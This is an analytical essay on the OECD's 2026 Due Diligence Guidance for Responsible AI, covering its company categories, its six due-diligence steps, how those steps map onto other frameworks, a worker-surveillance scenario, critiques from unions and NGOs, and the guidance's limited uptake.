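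Such a person has a somewhat better case before an NCP than in 2019. They can complain under the technology chapter and cite the AI Principles as a standard that the company should have considered, but the company can reply that governments only encouraged it to consider them.

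## The 2026 guidance on due diligence for AI

The parts of the OECD that wrote separately about companies and AI in 2019 worked together on the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026. The Investment Committee, which deals with the MNE Guidelines, and the Digital Policy Committee, which deals with the AI Principles, jointly oversaw the project and had both approved the text on 26 January.

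The guidance builds on a 2023 OECD report, *Advancing accountability in AI*, which set out the steps that several existing frameworks for managing AI risk have in common: define what a system is for, assess the risks, treat them and keep monitoring. The OECD uses these steps in the guidance's glossary to translate between its own terms and those of other bodies. The guidance's three groups of companies also come from that report.

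After governments revised the AI Principles in May 2024, ministers instructed the Digital Policy Committee to write practical guidance on them. According to the OECD, the work drew on an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society. TUAC, OECD Watch and Business at OECD, which represents employers, commented on the text.

Abelson and Bijelic (2026) introduced the guidance on the OECD's AI website in *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*. They report that all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. The backers include the United States, where many of the largest AI developers are headquartered.

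### Suppliers, developers and users

The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Suppliers provide the inputs for AI systems, such as labelled data, code, chips, cloud computing or money. Developers design, build, adapt, test, release or run the systems. Users are companies in any industry that rely on AI in their operations or products. A company that rents out computing power, trains models and uses them in its own offices belongs to all three groups.

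The guidance leaves out the mining of raw materials and the manufacture of hardware components, which the OECD covers elsewhere. It also uses "deploy" differently from the EU AI Act. In the guidance, to deploy a system is to make it available, which is a developer's job, whereas a "deployer" under the Act is an organisation that uses one. A compliance officer using both texts could easily apply the wrong advice.

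Most of the practical examples are for developers, and few are for users. Still, the advice to users is better than the two questions they got in 2021. The OECD now suggests that they list every use of AI in the company, decide which ones need a closer look and, where technically feasible, test the output independently. Such a test might have exposed the faults in the voice recognition software at ETS. But the advice to review how humans will oversee the output is for developers, even though the user's own reviewers also failed at ETS.

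### The six steps for AI

The six steps are the same as in 2018. The table gives one or two of the actions that the OECD suggests for each.

| Step | Suggested actions |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Policies and management | Make the board responsible for the company's conduct on AI. Set levels of severity and likelihood that trigger closer checks. |
| 2. Finding harm | Run every new system through a short questionnaire and examine the risky ones in depth. Flag risky sales and investigate them before approval. |
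| 3. Stopping and reducing harm | Release a system gradually as evidence about its risks comes in. Restrict certain customers, features or uses. |
| 4. Checking results | Record the tests and metrics used. Review or audit periodically whether the company kept its commitments. |
| 5. Reporting | Publish the main risks, the criteria for ranking them and details of the safety tests. |
| 6. Remedy | Compensate people, apologise or pay for their care. Shut the system down if that is what it takes to prevent a repeat. |

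The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers and cannot investigate them all, so the OECD lets it start with the areas where harm is likely to be most significant. The questionnaire in Step 2 is a sensible way to do this. The OECD's examples of severe harm involve an AI system that helps set prison sentences, where the harm is grave, a biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families, where it is widespread, and a chatbot that recommends self-harm, where it is irreversible.

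In the 2026 guidance, the OECD does not repeat its 2018 rule that, for human rights, severity matters more than likelihood. It expects a developer facing an unlikely but very severe risk and a likely but milder one to monitor both, and to be ready to respond to whichever it considers most significant at the time. The 2018 guidance remains the foundation, so the rule presumably still applies. It would have been worth restating, because the high-risk uses that the OECD lists include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where even a small probability of harm matters a great deal.

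Some of the advice in Step 3 is concrete. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one instead. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, it should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. It should also set a high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of harm. The OECD offers many of the other suggestions only as things to "consider".

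Suppliers and users have to deal with harm done by the developers they work with. To do this, the OECD recommends focusing on "control points", the few companies that many others do business with, such as chip makers, developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) and very large online platforms. A company that checks whether these control points do their own due diligence can skip a detailed check of everyone else.

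This would save a lot of work, but control points are also the companies customers have the least leverage over. The OECD admits that some of them are difficult or impossible to leave. It advises a company in that position to record the problem internally, keep monitoring and perhaps explain publicly why it is staying, though these steps do little for the person harmed.

Step 4 clearly improves on the 2021 chapter, which left that step out when matching due diligence to the AI Principles. The OECD now wants companies to look for risks they missed, to ask whether their consultation of affected people was timely and safe, and to share information about incidents with those people, governments and researchers. Step 5 adds reporting on attempts to get around a system's safeguards. The OECD limits public reporting to what commercial confidentiality, competition law and security allow, so a reluctant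 company can withhold a lot of information.

The guidance gives remedy the least attention. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* counts seven, sixteen and five practical examples under the three parts of Step 1. Step 6 has two, and the first mostly restates the general duty to provide remedy. The second is for a company that is only directly linked to the harm to press its business partner to provide remedy. A separate box lists forms of remedy and places to seek it, including courts, NCPs and independent audits of algorithms, but a company learns little about what it would owe, for example, an applicant its software wrongly rejected.

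### How the steps match other frameworks

Each step opens with a table of related provisions in other laws, standards and codes. The table for Step 1 has 18 entries, including guidelines from Japan, Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Of these, companies will probably care most about the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The OECD matches them as follows, in shortened form.

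| Step | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Risk and quality management systems (Articles 9 and 17) | Govern | AI policies; most of the standard in a broad sense |
| 2 | Identifying risks (Articles 9 and 55) | Govern, Map | Planning; impact assessment |
| 3 | Managing risks; transparency duties (Articles 9, 50 and 55) | Map, Manage | Risk treatment; data quality |
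| 4 | Testing; monitoring after sale (Articles 9, 55, 60 and 72) | Measure | Performance evaluation; improvement |
| 5 | Information for deployers; documentation; incident reports (Articles 13, 53 and 55) | Manage | Communication |
| 6 | No entry | No entry | No entry |

A company that already follows one of these frameworks can use the tables to see which steps it has partly covered, but it can't assume those steps are complete, because the OECD warns that the tables do not establish equivalence. The glossary gives some of the reasons. Due diligence covers harm done by business partners, while most other frameworks concentrate on the organisation's own systems. NIST also lists accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else as possible responses, but under the MNE Guidelines a company can't address a risk to other people by accepting it.

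Only seven of the 18 frameworks appear in the table's last row, Step 6, which covers remedy. A framework missing from that row may still address remedy. The OECD leaves the Council of Europe's method out of Step 6, for example, but lists its provisions on "access to remedies" under Step 3. Still, the general pattern is probably right, since the OECD itself considers remedy and the involvement of affected people the two areas where other frameworks are least complete. Unfortunately, the OECD's own advice on remedy is very short.

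### The worker-surveillance scenario

The OECD uses invented cases to show when a company causes a harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it. In one, Company X develops and runs a system that analyses camera footage, emails and internal messages to measure workers' productivity. The system can also flag workers who seem tired or aggressive, or who often speak negatively about the company.

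Company A buys the system for a warehouse. Authorities have reportedly fined Company A for union busting and monitoring workers without their informed consent. The company uses the system's analysis of employee sentiment to help decide whom to dismiss, and dismisses people it believes are organising a union.

Company A causes this harm, and the OECD concludes, on two grounds, that Company X contributes to it. Company X designed a system whose intended use was likely to do harm and did not build in sufficient safeguards. It then supplied the system to a customer whose record made the harm more likely. Company X therefore has to stop its contribution and help provide remedy for the dismissed workers.

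In the other version, Company X gives a university access to the same system for a study of worker productivity. The university also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not contribute to the harm, because the university's reported purpose was unlikely to do harm and the university was not a foreseeably risky customer.

The comparison shows that a seller's responsibility depends partly on what it could have known about the buyer. That is more helpful than the 2019 paper's category of "intentional misuse", which would probably cover both buyers.

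But the OECD is rather generous to Company X in the university case. The software and its missing safeguards are the same. A university is also an employer, and could plausibly use a tool for monitoring workers on its own staff. The OECD says elsewhere in the guidance that companies should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a respectable customer with a harmless stated purpose is enough to clear the seller, vendors have an incentive to accept such statements without asking many questions.

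The OECD also doesn't explain what Company X should do once it finds out. By the usual definitions, the company is probably directly linked to the harm, so it should use its leverage. Since it operates the system, it could presumably cut off the university's access. Doing nothing would be risky, as another scenario shows. A developer of software that detects skin cancer buys labelled images from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing them. The developer is at first only directly linked to this harm, but the OECD warns that it may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing about the problem.

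### The dispute over a risk-agnostic text

The guidance does not list the harms that AI can do. The OECD explains that it takes "a risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". Its other reasons are that existing frameworks already describe the risks, that they differ in which ones they cover, and that each company should work out its own priorities as understanding of AI changes.

TUAC called this a missed opportunity on the day of publication. It argued that if the OECD had recommended specific measures for specific risks, unions could have compared them with what a company does and negotiated over the difference. Without them, it said, the guidance is "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC also objected that the OECD gives stakeholders no role in monitoring risks or deciding what to do about them, and does not acknowledge collective bargaining.

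OECD Watch likewise regrets the lack of a list with worked examples covering human rights, labour, the environment and competition. It also criticises the OECD for not singling out governments as users of AI and, in repressive states, as possible abusers of it. OECD Watch still finds the guidance useful because it applies all six steps to AI, includes suppliers and users as well as developers, and stresses involving affected people throughout. It recommends that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints and policy work.

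Parts of TUAC's criticism go too far. TUAC says that the guidance makes no reference to the risks AI poses to workers in the workplace, but the surveillance scenario covers those risks and the use of AI against a union. The OECD also suggests a plan that lets stakeholders, including unions, "assess and monitor" how a company carries out its processes. TUAC is right about collective bargaining, which the OECD does not mention in its advice on any of the six steps. One scenario is also a poor substitute for advice on what an employer should do.

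OECD Watch's point about governments is stronger. The new guidance has no equivalent to the 2021 chapter's questions for vendors that sell to governments, although the OECD includes policing and border control among its high-risk uses and tells companies not to contribute to the use of AI to repress peaceful protest. These vendors would therefore still benefit from consulting the older chapter.

The OECD's reason seems weak, because the rights that the 2019 paper lists, covering privacy, discrimination and fair trial, are as relevant to AI now as they were then. Specific techniques and references to other texts become outdated much faster, and the guidance is full of both. Its only named example of a "state-of-the-art" alignment technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. The source is from 2023, and the technique was already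 an odd choice for 2026. The tables of provisions will need correction whenever a legislature amends a law.

The OECD names specific harms elsewhere. In the post that introduced the guidance, Abelson and Bijelic describe the low pay and psychological distress of people who label data, the energy and water that data centres consume, leaks of personal data and damaging deepfakes. The OECD mentions discriminatory hiring and invasive monitoring of workers on its web page about technology. A short list of such harms in the guidance, marked as incomplete, would have given unions a starting point and left companies free to add to it.

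### What force the guidance has

The guidance is voluntary, like the standards it explains. The OECD notes that legislators increasingly build due diligence expectations from the MNE Guidelines into law, but warns companies not to treat the guidance as "a blueprint for compliance". A company that follows it carefully could still break the EU AI Act.

The guidance may have its most direct effect on complaints. The OECD expects NCPs to find it useful when they decide whether a company has departed from the MNE Guidelines. It could help in cases like the complaint about a Swiss bank's relationship with a Chinese surveillance technology firm, which the OECD mentioned in 2021. The guidance counts providers of capital among the suppliers of AI inputs, and the OECD says investors can raise concerns with the company, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors and, as a last resort, sell.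 A complainant could now ask which of these steps the bank had tried, though the NCP still couldn't compel the bank to answer.

The OECD conceded in its 2021 chapter that voluntary standards had not brought enough uptake. More recent figures are consistent with this, although they cover responsible business conduct in general, not AI. For its first *Responsible Business Outlook*, the OECD (2026) analysed disclosures by the world's 10,000 largest listed companies. A quarter of them report training suppliers or working with them on environmental and social issues, according to the OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026). Only 7% build social policies for their supply chain into their purchasing, and 3% disclose improvements in health and safety at their suppliers. Some companies may do more than they disclose, but this seems unlikely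 to explain most of the gap.

Governments have meanwhile moved towards binding rules. According to the same release, 84% of OECD members, and 67% of the countries that adhere to the MNE Guidelines, have some regulation related to due diligence. These figures include laws that only require companies to report, as well as measures aimed at particular products or markets, so they don't show that most of these countries require companies to prevent harm.

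In July 2026 the OECD launched an online tool that compares 20 due diligence policies (Croatian National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct, *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies*, 2026). Users can see how each policy treats the six steps, which subjects it covers, and whether it applies to a company's suppliers, to what happens after a sale, or to both. What happens after a sale is especially important for AI, because a law that covers only suppliers would apply to the firm that labels images for a developer but not to the warehouse that uses the developer's surveillance software to find union organisers.

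Investors could apply pressure where the law does not. In *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) report that AI received 61% of all venture capital in 2025, but that investors have no common way to check whether an AI company lives up to the OECD's principles. The OECD gives the example of a coalition of investors that, from 2022, approached 44 technology companies with no published AI principles. This helped persuade 14 more companies to announce some, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark the investors were using. The result is real but modest, because publishing principles is only part of Step 1 and a company can easily rewrite them, as Google did.

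The OECD also promised an online tool for the AI guidance. OECD Watch expected it to include models for applying the guidance to specific risks and types of user, which would partly answer the critics. Australia's NCP announced that the OECD would launch the tool between 29 June and 3 July 2026, the week of the MNE Guidelines' fiftieth anniversary. The OECD's list of highlights for its anniversary forum included a report on NCPs and the *Outlook*, but no AI tool. The policy comparison tool from July is a different project. In October the OECD's AI website offered several other tools, including a catalogue of methods and a monitor of AI incidents, but none for the guidance, so the promised tool is probably late.

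Australia's National Contact Point recommends the guidance to companies as the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. The OECD and KCAB, an arbitration body in Seoul, have issued a Korean translation. So far, however, no company appears to have reported publicly that it has put the guidance into practice.
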